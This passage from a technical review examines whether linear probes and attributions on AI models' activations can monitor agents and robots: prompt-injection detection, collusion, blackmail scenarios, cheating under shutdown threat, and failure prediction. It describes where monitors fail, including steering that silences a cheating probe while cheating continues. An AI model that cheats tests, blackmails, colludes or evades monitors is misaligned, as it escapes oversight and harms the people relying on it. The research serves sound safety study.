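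Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise probe for further tests. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and returns the highest average. The table compares it with some of the alternatives.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
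| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Some of the averaging probes' misses may come from poorly placed thresholds rather than poor ranking, because the researchers set every threshold on short prompts.

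Probe errors were harder to fix on conversations that began harmlessly and slowly turned into attacks. The selected probe missed a quarter of these attacks, even though the training data included such conversations. The moving-average probe caught nearly all of them, but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to classify the same attacks, missed 13.5%. Combining a probe with Flash gave the lowest overall error, although the error bars were wide. In this combination, Flash's classification was used only when the probe's result was uncertain, which happened for about 8% of prompts.

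These failures occurred without the model's actions shaping its inputs, so a probe could fail in the same way when an agent reads long files, regardless of how the agent came to open them. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe can flag a run partway through, which a monitor for agents would have to do.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Length is easier to deal with than a change in what a direction stands for. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in, and trained a probe to tell from the activations at the answer whether it was true. They then put a conversation in front of the questions and computed

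margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that the probe still ranks true answers above false ones overall.

One conversation was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. After Gemma read it, the margin stayed positive for general questions, mostly basic science, but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A conversation about chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god, had the same effect. The researchers had already made the probe more robust by including in its training data a prompt that tells the model to give the opposite of every real answer.

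Gemma's answers changed as well. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones. The probe may therefore have still tracked something real, such as which answer suits the role the model is playing, even though it failed as a detector of truth. Two further results fit this explanation. The margin swung back and forth with the speaker when Gemma read a script in which two models argued opposite sides, and it changed much less when Gemma read science-fiction stories, including one about a conscious language model.

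Most of these conversations were fixed scripts that Gemma had not written. To check whether that mattered, Lampinen and colleagues held the conversation about consciousness live, repeating the user's side as closely as possible and letting Gemma write its own replies. The margin reversed again, in much the same way. Since replaying a script also reverses the margin, a context shift can explain the result without feedback. But the comparison covers only one conversation and does not rule out a small feedback effect.

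It is also unclear how often this happens in ordinary agent work, where a model rarely spends ten turns defending a claim about its own nature. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so a researcher who checks a probe only on a small model could miss it.

### A weak signal from 200 prompts

*What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, a post from the SPEC-GAP project, reports poor results from a probe meant to detect agents that secretly work together against the others in a group. Earlier work on a 70-billion-parameter model had separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of at least 0.96. With Llama-3.1-8B, the SPEC-GAP team got between 0.61 and 0.66, depending on the layer. The probe's probabilities had a larger squared error than always answering 50% would have had.

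The team had planned to study several agents passing information to one another, but these first results came from 200 fixed prompts. Half the prompts told the model to collude and half told it to act honestly. The labels came from the instructions, so a model told to collude counted as colluding even if it didn't.

When the team held out whole scenarios, the AUROC fell in eight of the nine layers, to between 0.55 and 0.63. The post suggests that the ordinary split had overstated the probe's reliability. That may be true, but the average drop was 0.03, which is within the noise. Each held-out scenario had only four prompts, and the scores varied so much between scenarios that the average over all 50 has a standard error of about 0.05.

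A simple classifier based on word counts clearly separated the two kinds of system prompt, so the input contained information that the probe failed to recover from the activations at the prompt's last token. A larger dataset or a different token position might have helped. The experiment provides little evidence about agents, because no agent acted in it. The team has since moved to live runs, in which the model writes every message and action request.

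### Prompt injection in recorded runs

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had far more data and much better results in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. The researchers recorded runs of eight open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools. They planned about 60,000 runs for each model they tested in full. Before each of the agent's turns, a linear probe predicted whether the latest tool result contained an attack.

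The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of task suite, attack and agent instructions, then tested them on 16 combinations in which the suite, attack and instructions were all new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the models, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. These figures slightly overstate the probes' accuracy because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the test data. But the probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on about 15,000 decision points from two other benchmarks.

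Dong and colleagues also passed transcripts from the other models through Qwen3-8B, and its probe did about as well as the probes trained on the models that produced the transcripts. It evidently made little difference whether a model was processing the results of its own actions or another model's. A probe on a small open model could therefore be used to monitor a closed model for attacks.

The choice of label may explain why the probes transferred so well. Whether a tool result contains an attack depends only on the text, not on what the agent has done or will do next. The label doesn't indicate whether the agent will obey the attack. In the harder AgentDojo settings, Qwen3.5-27B followed the attacker's instructions in 34.6% of runs even though its activations contained a strong signal of the attack.

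An earlier study with 80 agent trajectories warned that probes like these may learn shortcuts in the dataset. Dong and colleagues respond that the dataset may have been too small. When they trained the Qwen3-8B probe on very few examples, its AUROC rose quickly on the training data but lagged on new combinations, and the gap narrowed as they added data. This makes their explanation plausible, but they did not rerun the earlier study. Their probe also reached an AUROC of 0.909 on new combinations with only 256 examples. The earlier study's 80 trajectories, with several turns each, could supply about that many, so something besides size may have contributed to its failure.

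Dong and colleagues also tested a defence that inserted a short passage of reasoning about injections at the start of the agent's reply when the probe's score was high. The attack success rate fell from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B. These rates depend on both the probe's accuracy and the effect of the inserted text, so they don't show how well the probe read the altered runs.

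### Harmful steps on the command line

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded three small language models working through 194 command-line tasks, about half of them malicious, in a sealed environment. Before each command, a linear probe classified the coming step as harmful or benign. On tasks not used in training, it was right for 99.2% of steps with LLaMA-3.1-8B, 97.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B and 95.4% with Gemma-2-9B. These are again results for the layers that scored best on the test data.

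The probe was also applied one step before harmful commands, where it flagged 92.3% of cases for LLaMA and 96.8% for Qwen. These scores are weak evidence that it can predict harm, because the test included no other cases, and a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The percentages also suggest very small samples, perhaps 12 of 13 cases and 30 of 31.

Both results have another possible explanation. In the training data, all the harmful steps came from malicious tasks, while the benign steps came from benign tasks or from malicious tasks that the agent had refused. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the user had asked for something malicious and the agent had not refused. It would then also fire one step early, because the request is in the history from the beginning. Luo and colleagues included benign steps that imitate the form of malicious commands, but this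 would not prevent the probe from relying on the request.

Their test of prompt injection supports this reading. When the user's task was benign and the malicious instruction arrived through the environment, the probe no longer fired reliably, which the researchers describe as a shift away from the training data. Steering by hand at the step where the attack arrived, using activation dimensions chosen from the probe's weights, still cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. The probe's weights therefore still identified useful dimensions, even though its score did not show when to steer.

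### Beliefs about a grid

Probes can also read what an agent believes about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), from Project Telos, studies GPT-OSS-20B as it moves through simulated grids with obstacles. The researchers compare its moves with the shortest route and train probes on its activations to decode a map of the grid and its planned moves. They want to distinguish agents that have a different goal from agents that have the right goal but a mistaken picture of their surroundings.

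The data come from the agent's own runs, and the real grid is known at every step, so a researcher can check the decoded map wherever the agent goes. If the map and the grid differ, either the agent has a false belief or the probe has misread a correct one. The agent's moves can help show which. If a detour makes no sense on the real grid but avoids a wall that exists only on the decoded map, the probe has probably read the agent correctly. Measuring the probe's accuracy against the real grid would count this as a probe error.

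### Probes on a model that training has changed

In the examples so far, the model's weights stayed the same. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims, so the probes then had to work on a changed model. Monitoring probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and separate reward probes scored its retractions and corrections.

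People often expect a model trained on rewards from probes to learn to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model could then raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. When they ran the reward probes on the new model's activations after training, the share of false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted hardly changed. This suggests that the probes still worked, although the test used a single training run.

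Training did not reward the model based on the monitoring probes' outputs, but these probes also had to work on the model's new activations. The researchers measured precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) and recall (the share of false claims that were flagged) during live generation.

| What happened to the corrections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Saved separately | 0.88 | 0.61 |
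| Inserted into the text before the model continued | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data and a recall of 0.56 in the live test. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a probe can rank claims well and still miss many of them at a strict threshold, here 0.7. The live test also relied on another probe to find where each claim began and ended, whereas a stronger model had marked the claims in the validation data. The low recall therefore can't be attributed to training alone.

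The two rows of the table differ mainly in feedback, because inserted corrections become part of what the model reads next. These corrections made the model more careful, which accounted for 35 points of the total 58% reduction in false claims. Having fewer false claims could by itself lower precision, because a larger share of the probe's alarms will be mistaken even if it reads each claim as well as before. Recall doesn't depend on the number of false claims in this way, so its fall from 0.61 to 0.56 may be a small effect of feedback on the probe. It could also be noise, since Prasad and colleagues give no error bars. They do report clear harm from feedback in occasional cases, when repeated or severe corrections pushed the model so far from normal text that its output broke down.

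### Failure warnings for robots

For robots, researchers have mostly used probes to predict failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, with 100 recorded runs in each condition. A black rectangle over part of the camera image cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on these occluded runs to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed runs. A measure of how much OpenVLA's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

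The test runs, however, had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so Mahato and Ren say only that the activations separate the two kinds of step in hindsight. Elapsed time may also have helped the probe. If a run failed by reaching the time limit, the steps to be detected were its last ones, and a probe that only tracked progress through the run would have found them. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

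They also let the warnings affect live runs with undisturbed images, replacing OpenVLA's action with a dummy action whenever a warning was active. The probe averaged 3.32 warnings per episode. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA had failed in 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs. The threshold also made frequent warnings likely. It was the 95th percentile of the scores on those same runs, so about one step in twenty had to exceed it, however good the probe was.

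A probe on activations is worth the trouble only if it adds something to what anyone can see from outside. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built a detector that provides this comparison. Robot models that plan in chunks often replan before finishing a chunk, so successive plans overlap. ActProbe uses two numbers from these plans:

- the average squared difference between the old and new plans for the same moments
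- the overall size of the planned movements

A small network estimates the probability of failure from their history, the time elapsed and a description of the task, so its inputs are not quite limited to actions.

Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE, a family of detectors that read a robot model's activations. They trained all the detectors on recorded runs of four VLAs in simulation, then measured how well each could predict failure from the first quarter of a run. Averaging their results gives these AUROCs:

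| Detector | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| SAFE-MLP, the best activation probe overall | 0.762 | 0.648 |

ActProbe's advantage over the activation probe comes almost entirely from new tasks. For OpenVLA, the activation probe scored higher on familiar tasks (0.809 against 0.763) and lower on new ones (0.679 against 0.738). This helps explain why Mahato and Ren's activation probe beat an action signal by a wide margin, since they tested on familiar tasks and starting positions. They also used a different action signal.

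A robot model computes its actions from its activations, so the activations should contain nearly all the information in the actions. If a probe on activations does worse than one on actions, it has probably learned details specific to the training scenes. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation. They trained on only 50 runs per task, but ActProbe's lead grew when they quadrupled the data in two of the settings.

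ActProbe's clock may account for part of that lead. Failed runs usually last until the time limit, while successful ones can end early. If the first quarter is measured against each run's own length, it contains more steps in failed runs, and a detector with a clock could use that difference to identify them.

Every detector did poorly on a physical robot. Huang and colleagues recorded a humanoid robot attempting two new picking tasks, 12 times each, and counted a detector as correct if it raised the alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of the 24 runs, and SAFE-MLP in five. Either always raising the alarm or never raising it would have been correct in at least 12 runs, because each run was either a failure or a success.

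## Does a signal that predicts an action also cause it?

A probe can predict an action by detecting the situation in which the action usually occurs. Suppose a robot closes its gripper once its hand is low enough over a mug. A feature that responds to the mug's handle filling the camera image would become active just before almost every grasp, so it would predict grasps very well on recordings. But switching it off might change nothing, because the robot times its grasp by height. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, since the handle and the grasp would still appear together. To find out whether the feature affects the grasp, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the grasp changes.

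The robot models that ignored instructions clearly encoded in their activations are an extreme case. A probe can also mix signals that affect the model's behaviour with signals that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of a statement in Gemma 2 9B, a language model they had told to answer falsely. They used an SAE to break the probe's direction into features. They ranked these features by their weight in the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

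Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, although this moved the probe's score about five times as much. Removing random features flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker when the researchers ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing 28 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing 28 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

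### Features that move a robot's arm

Ahmed and colleagues tested separately whether SAE features predict a robot's actions and whether they cause those actions. They named the features from a fixed list of concepts, using a method called MIND. Some concepts describe the current state, such as a bowl being in the gripper, and others describe the next action, such as a downward movement. For each feature and concept, they computed precision (the share of the feature's firings at which the concept is true) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences at which the feature fires).

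A feature was named after a concept only if it had fired at least 50 times and matched the concept with precision of at least 0.9 and recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualified, the feature was given the one with the highest recall. The name then had to meet the same limits on other episodes, with firings in at least five of them and no more than half of the firings in any one. In simulation, π0.5's features were named after 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the individual numbers in its activations. Because the recall limit is low, a feature can keep its name while missing most occurrences of the concept.

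Naming a feature this way establishes only that it predicts an action. To test causation, the team clamped one feature at a time to 1.5 times its highest value in the recordings during live simulated runs. They measured the share of steps on which the robot moved in the named direction. For OpenVLA, they ran 14 of these tests, covering seven kinds of movement across three groups of LIBERO tasks. In each group, they used a task that was new to the method and six to eight starting states.

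In 12 of the 14 tests, the share rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Clamping other features or adding random directions never raised it by more than 0.08. The table shows four of the tests.

| Movement and task group | No clamp | One feature | Random direction | Sum of features with that name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +x, Spatial | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Up, Goal | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
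| Down, Object | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Towards −x, Spatial | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Both exceptions were downward movements, and in both, the sum of the features named for that movement worked where a single feature did not. For −x the sum did much worse than a single feature, so features with the same name may have different effects. Some of the clamped features also did not fully meet the criteria for their names. When no feature met the criteria for a given movement, the team clamped the closest match, provided its precision was above one half.

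### A feature that moves the arm the wrong way

In π0.5, clamping the feature named for +x lowered the share of steps towards +x from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping random features gave a share of 0.48.

Ahmed and colleagues explained the result by computing a gradient. Let g be the gradient of the robot's movement along +x with respect to the activations, and let u be a feature's direction, with length 1. Adding a small amount δ of u changes the movement by about

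δ × ‖g‖ × cos(g, u)

so a negative cosine means that the feature pushes the arm towards −x. The team tested nine named features, the sums of four groups of them, and four probes trained with labels. All of these directions predicted a decision well, and every one had a negative cosine with the gradient for that decision, between −0.08 and −0.26. These values are small, but the activations have 1,024 dimensions, where a random direction would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Since the labelled probes showed the reversal too, the SAE did not cause it.

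The features that pointed along the gradient for +x were poor predictors. Of the 20 most closely aligned, 14 were labelled −x, with precision between 0.04 and 0.37, far too low for the label to be reliable. Clamping one of these features in live runs raised the share of steps towards +x from 0.36 to 1.00. On fixed inputs, clamping three such features also moved the predicted action towards +x, in proportion to the clamp's strength.

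Static and live tests therefore gave the same results about what the features cause. A researcher could have found the reversal without a live run by changing the activations on saved inputs and measuring the movement. The live runs also showed the effect on task success, which fell from 1.00 to 0.00 under the clamp that moved the arm towards +x at every step, because an arm that only moves one way can't return to an object it has passed.

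Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. One possible reason is that the model builds each movement by correcting random noise. Suppose x is the partly corrected draft, x̂ is the network's internal reading of that draft, and m is the movement the network is aiming for. If the last correction is m − x̂, the final movement is

x + (m − x̂)

By this stage the draft is close to m, so x̂ is high when the arm is about to move towards +x. A probe that reads x̂ therefore predicts the movement well. But raising x̂ by 1 lowers the final movement by 1, because the network corrects for an excess that the draft doesn't contain. On the physical robot, the team found that 57% to 59% of the variance in the action expert's input at the last step came from a copy of the movement the model was generating. That fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

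Reversals also occur in language models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors:

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Here the concept's probability is the total probability of the words that express it. Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output. Responsiveness is highest when the concept's words are already plausible in the context but not certain. Alignment, which can be negative, is the correlation between the changes the push causes and the words that express the concept. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could make the push suppress the concept.

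All three factors depend on the context, and an agent's context changes after every action. A direction that promotes a concept at one step may therefore do little at the next, or work against it. Shafran and Geva partly reconciled reading with steering by training probes only on the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by 3%.

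### Probes that read the situation

Developers want a probe that warns them before an agent does something harmful. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested three candidates on three families of language model, and none was a reliable monitor.

The first candidate was a direction that perfectly separated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from a fine-tuned version of the same model, with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score crossed the alarm threshold in none of 143 contexts recorded just before the model's turn, and in none of 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe reply that the researchers had begun for it. A lower threshold might have caught some of these cases, but the AUROC measured how well the direction separated the two models, not how well it separated safe actions from unsafe ones.

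For the second test, the researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of unsafe openings like these. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained in one subject area and tested in another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations.

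The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The emotion scores made sense as descriptions of the text. When two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. Steering with the emotion directions was also less specific than it had seemed, because directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and weather also weakened the contrast.

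The states match because activations at one token in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. If an agent will turn to blackmail because of an email it has not yet opened, no probe can detect that decision before the agent opens the email. Until then, a probe could at most detect that the model or its situation is of a kind that often leads to blackmail.

### Cheating and authorisation

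*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a probe that detects cheating but does not control it. The evidence is weak because the post studies one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and the forum's automatic filter rejected the post. The model plays a coding assistant that has failed a test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can keep trying honestly or use a forbidden shortcut, such as setting a variable that marks its solution as verified.

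Probes that read the model's activations before its reply predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when their training data included the experimental conditions they were tested on. On a condition left out of training, they scored between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing. These probes had learned which conditions led to more cheating.

The author trained another probe on the replies themselves, then subtracted its direction from the activations while the model wrote new replies. Two larger language models judged whether each reply cheated. Averaged over three conditions, the cheating rate did not change according to one judge and fell by nine percentage points according to the other, with almost all of the drop in one condition. With 30 to 50 replies per condition, the experiment could have missed a change of 20 points in any single condition. The judges also disagreed widely,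 counting 80% and 33% of replies as cheating in one condition without the subtraction.

Even if the null result is right, it may simply reflect the probe's training data. The probe was trained on replies in which the model had already written the cheating code, so it may have learned to detect that code, which is a consequence of the decision to cheat.

A separate "authorisation" direction did change the cheating rate. The author built it from 100 pairs of stories in which an AI agent takes an action with or without permission, by subtracting one set of average activations from the other. In the scenario with the largest effect, the model cheated in 65% of replies without steering, 20% with the direction subtracted and 72% with it added. The difference between adding and subtracting was statistically clear in seven of ten comparisons. Steering had no clear effect when cheating meant inserting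 a row into a database. Only one judge scored these replies.

The post concludes that adding a direction can control cheating but that suppressing a probe's direction cannot. The experiments don't isolate that difference, because the two directions came from different data and the author applied them at different layers. The authorisation direction also reduced cheating when the author subtracted it. Adding and subtracting both directions at the same layer would be a more informative comparison.

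### Readable from the start of training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed the gap between reading and steering through training. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released copies saved along the way. Xun tested six sizes at eight points, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of task. At each point Xun trained a probe to read the correct answer, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the effect e on the model's preference for that answer. The score was

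z = (e − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of random directions of the same length.

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000 in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one. In four of the other five, it pushed the model away from the correct answer, always within the first 2,000 steps. The one clear positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, disappeared by step 16,000. In 48 independent tests, about two z values would fall outside −2 to 2 by chance.

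Causal effects mostly never appeared in these models, and no model showed a clear effect at the end of training, although the paper's title suggests that they appear late. The probes' early success may also have little to do with what the models had learned. Early in training, the largest model's own answers were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.524, so a nearly perfect probe was probably detecting differences in the wording of the prompts. By the end, the model's answers reached 0.909. It must have used some information in its activations to produce them, but adding the probe's direction did not reproduce that effect.

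### When prediction is enough

A developer who only wants a warning could argue that the signal a monitor reads doesn't need to cause the action. A barometer helps predict storms, even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Xun similarly argues that probes can detect a behavior where they fail to control it. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* proposes a monitor of this kind, with linear probes for 18 signs of misaligned thinking.

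The π0.5 features that moved the arm the wrong way support the reply, because they were part of a good failure detector. For each named feature, Ahmed and colleagues recorded whether it was active, how often it had been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it had switched on or off. They trained a classifier on these numbers to estimate whether a run was failing, and compared it with one that used the full activations.

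| Model and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| π0.5 on a physical arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a physical arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

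On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the named features caught 99% of failures with false alarms on 3% of successful runs. The full activations caught 95% with false alarms on 6%. The LingBot-VLA scores are lower partly because the team used only the first few frames of each run, and most failures to lift the pot happened later. The team did this because failed runs last longer, and the classifiers could otherwise have used run length to identify them.

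On the physical arm, the 95% intervals for both classifiers include chance performance. There were only 19 attempts at one task and 22 at the other, and an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Another version of the monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures on the pot task, with one false alarm in eight successes. The team picked this version as the best of several designs, so it might do worse on new attempts.

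MIND was less successful at explaining failures than at detecting them. A language model diagnosed failures from the record of named features, but it identified the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases on the physical pot task.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) also found a signal in π0.5 that worked for monitoring but not for steering. Their probe estimated the share of a task that remained, with an R² of 0.95. They then shifted the activations on recorded demonstrations so that the probe would indicate a later stage of the task. The model did not plan the movements for that stage, and probes on later layers showed no change. They tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

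To use the probe as a monitor, they compared its estimate τ̂ with the clock:

V = τ̂ − (1 − t/T)

where t is the time elapsed and T is the task's usual duration. A high V means that progress has stalled. In live simulated runs, the researchers blurred, covered or otherwise disturbed the camera image partway through. V separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.960, although they had fitted the probe only on undisturbed runs. SAFE-MLP, the activation-based detector that ActProbe beat on new tasks, scored 0.894 on kinds of disturbance absent from its training data. The clock may account for part of V's score, since V rises automatically once a run outlasts the usual duration.

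### When the usual link breaks

A monitor that detects an agent's situation relies on a link between that situation and the agent's action. Suppose 90% of an agent's harmful commands in the training data follow a failed test, and a probe detects failed tests perfectly, so it catches 90% of harmful commands. If the agent's actions later lead it to tasks where only 30% of harmful commands follow a failed test, the same probe will catch only 30%, even though it still detects failed tests perfectly.

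A small change in the input can greatly weaken the link between a signal and the action it predicts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from fixed prompts whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price lay between two limits. The AUROC of a probe on the prompt's last token fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

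They also tested a method that uses activations earlier experiments had shown to affect the answer. It copies those activations into prompts that the model answers correctly, then checks whether the output changes as it should. When the inputs changed, its AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.856, and it gave the best predictions for eight of ten input changes across five tasks. An ordinary probe on the same activations fell to 0.693, so using causal activations was not enough by itself to prevent a larger drop. An agent's own actions can cause similar changes in its inputs.

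The robot monitors also missed some failures. On the cup-stacking task, the best version of MIND's monitor detected all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first. Those four attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different fruit in the instruction, the probe's estimate of progress hardly changed. The robot went for the original fruit in all ten live runs with a changed instruction, so the monitor would probably have shown normal progress on a task nobody had requested. Retraining the probe with changed instructions made it respond to them, but reduced its R² to 0.33. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a detector's readings reversed on unfamiliar inputs.

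Developers can also make a probe unreliable by steering along the direction it monitors. If they subtract a cheating probe's direction from the activations, the probe's score will fall whether or not the agent cheats less. An alarm based on that score could then fail to go off while the agent keeps cheating.

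## Do attributions for single decisions explain whole episodes?

To explain why an agent failed, a researcher has to find out what its actions depended on, whereas a monitor only has to detect that the agent is likely to fail. Researchers often use attributions to find these dependencies, but each attribution covers one output, and an episode may contain hundreds of outputs.

### Scoring the inputs to one decision

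Let s(x) be the score that a model gives to one action, such as braking, when it receives the input x. A gradient method computes |∂s/∂x_i| for each part x_i of the input, which estimates how much a slight change in that part would change the score. A covering method hides one region of the input, for instance by blurring it, and runs the model again:

weight of the region = s(x) − s(x with the region hidden)

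Measuring an input's influence by its gradient and by hiding it can give different results. Suppose a robot closes its gripper whenever its hand is less than 3 cm above a mug. At 10 cm, a slight change in height doesn't alter the decision, so the gradient is zero, even though the decision depends only on height. Hiding the height reading might reveal the dependence. But the robot may never have received an input without that reading, so its response could partly be a reaction to the unfamiliar input.

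Neither method follows an action's effect on later inputs. Take a car that adjusts its brake gradually:

b_t = 0.9·b_(t−1) + 0.1·p_t

Here b_t is the brake pressure at step t, from 0 to 1, and p_t is 1 if a pedestrian is in the road and 0 otherwise. If a pedestrian steps out at step 1 and stays there, the pressure reaches 0.88 by step 20. At that step, the gradient is 0.9 for the previous pressure and 0.1 for the pedestrian. Hiding the pedestrian only at step 20 lowers the pressure to 0.78, but if the pedestrian had never been there, the car would not have braked. The pedestrian's gradient at step 20 is small because most of the pedestrian's effect on the pressure comes through the car's earlier braking.

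A car that repeats its last action, b_t = b_(t−1), has gradients of 1 and 0. These are close to 0.9 and 0.1, but this car never starts braking.

### The brake light

Imitation learning can produce something close to the second car. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard hidden. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as the cause.

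The problem is easy to miss in recordings. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. A network that detects pedestrians but makes random mistakes on 3% of frames would score lower. On the road, though, a car that brakes only when the light is on would never start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

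Besides using the brake light as an illustration, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts at two simple control tasks and three Atari games, with and without the expert's previous action among the inputs. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks made almost no errors on held-out expert data. In live runs, the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they scored fewer points than the others despite having a lower error on held-out data.

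They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a video game. Adding the car's recent path to the input improved predictions on recordings (perplexity fell from 0.989 to 0.834), but in live runs the car covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

To find out which inputs the expert used, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with an on-off switch for each input. They then ran it with different settings to learn which earned more reward. The recordings alone had not been enough to identify the right inputs, but in the control tasks this method did so within tens of episodes.

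Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the learner in these experiments observes everything relevant, so with unlimited data from every situation it would recover the expert's rule. They blame the errors on limited data or an unsuitable type of model, and say that feedback makes them worse. They also report reasonable results from repeating such experiments with stronger optimisation and other types of model. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for reading an attribution, since on both accounts the network relies on a trace of its own past actions and the harm doesn't show in the score on recordings.

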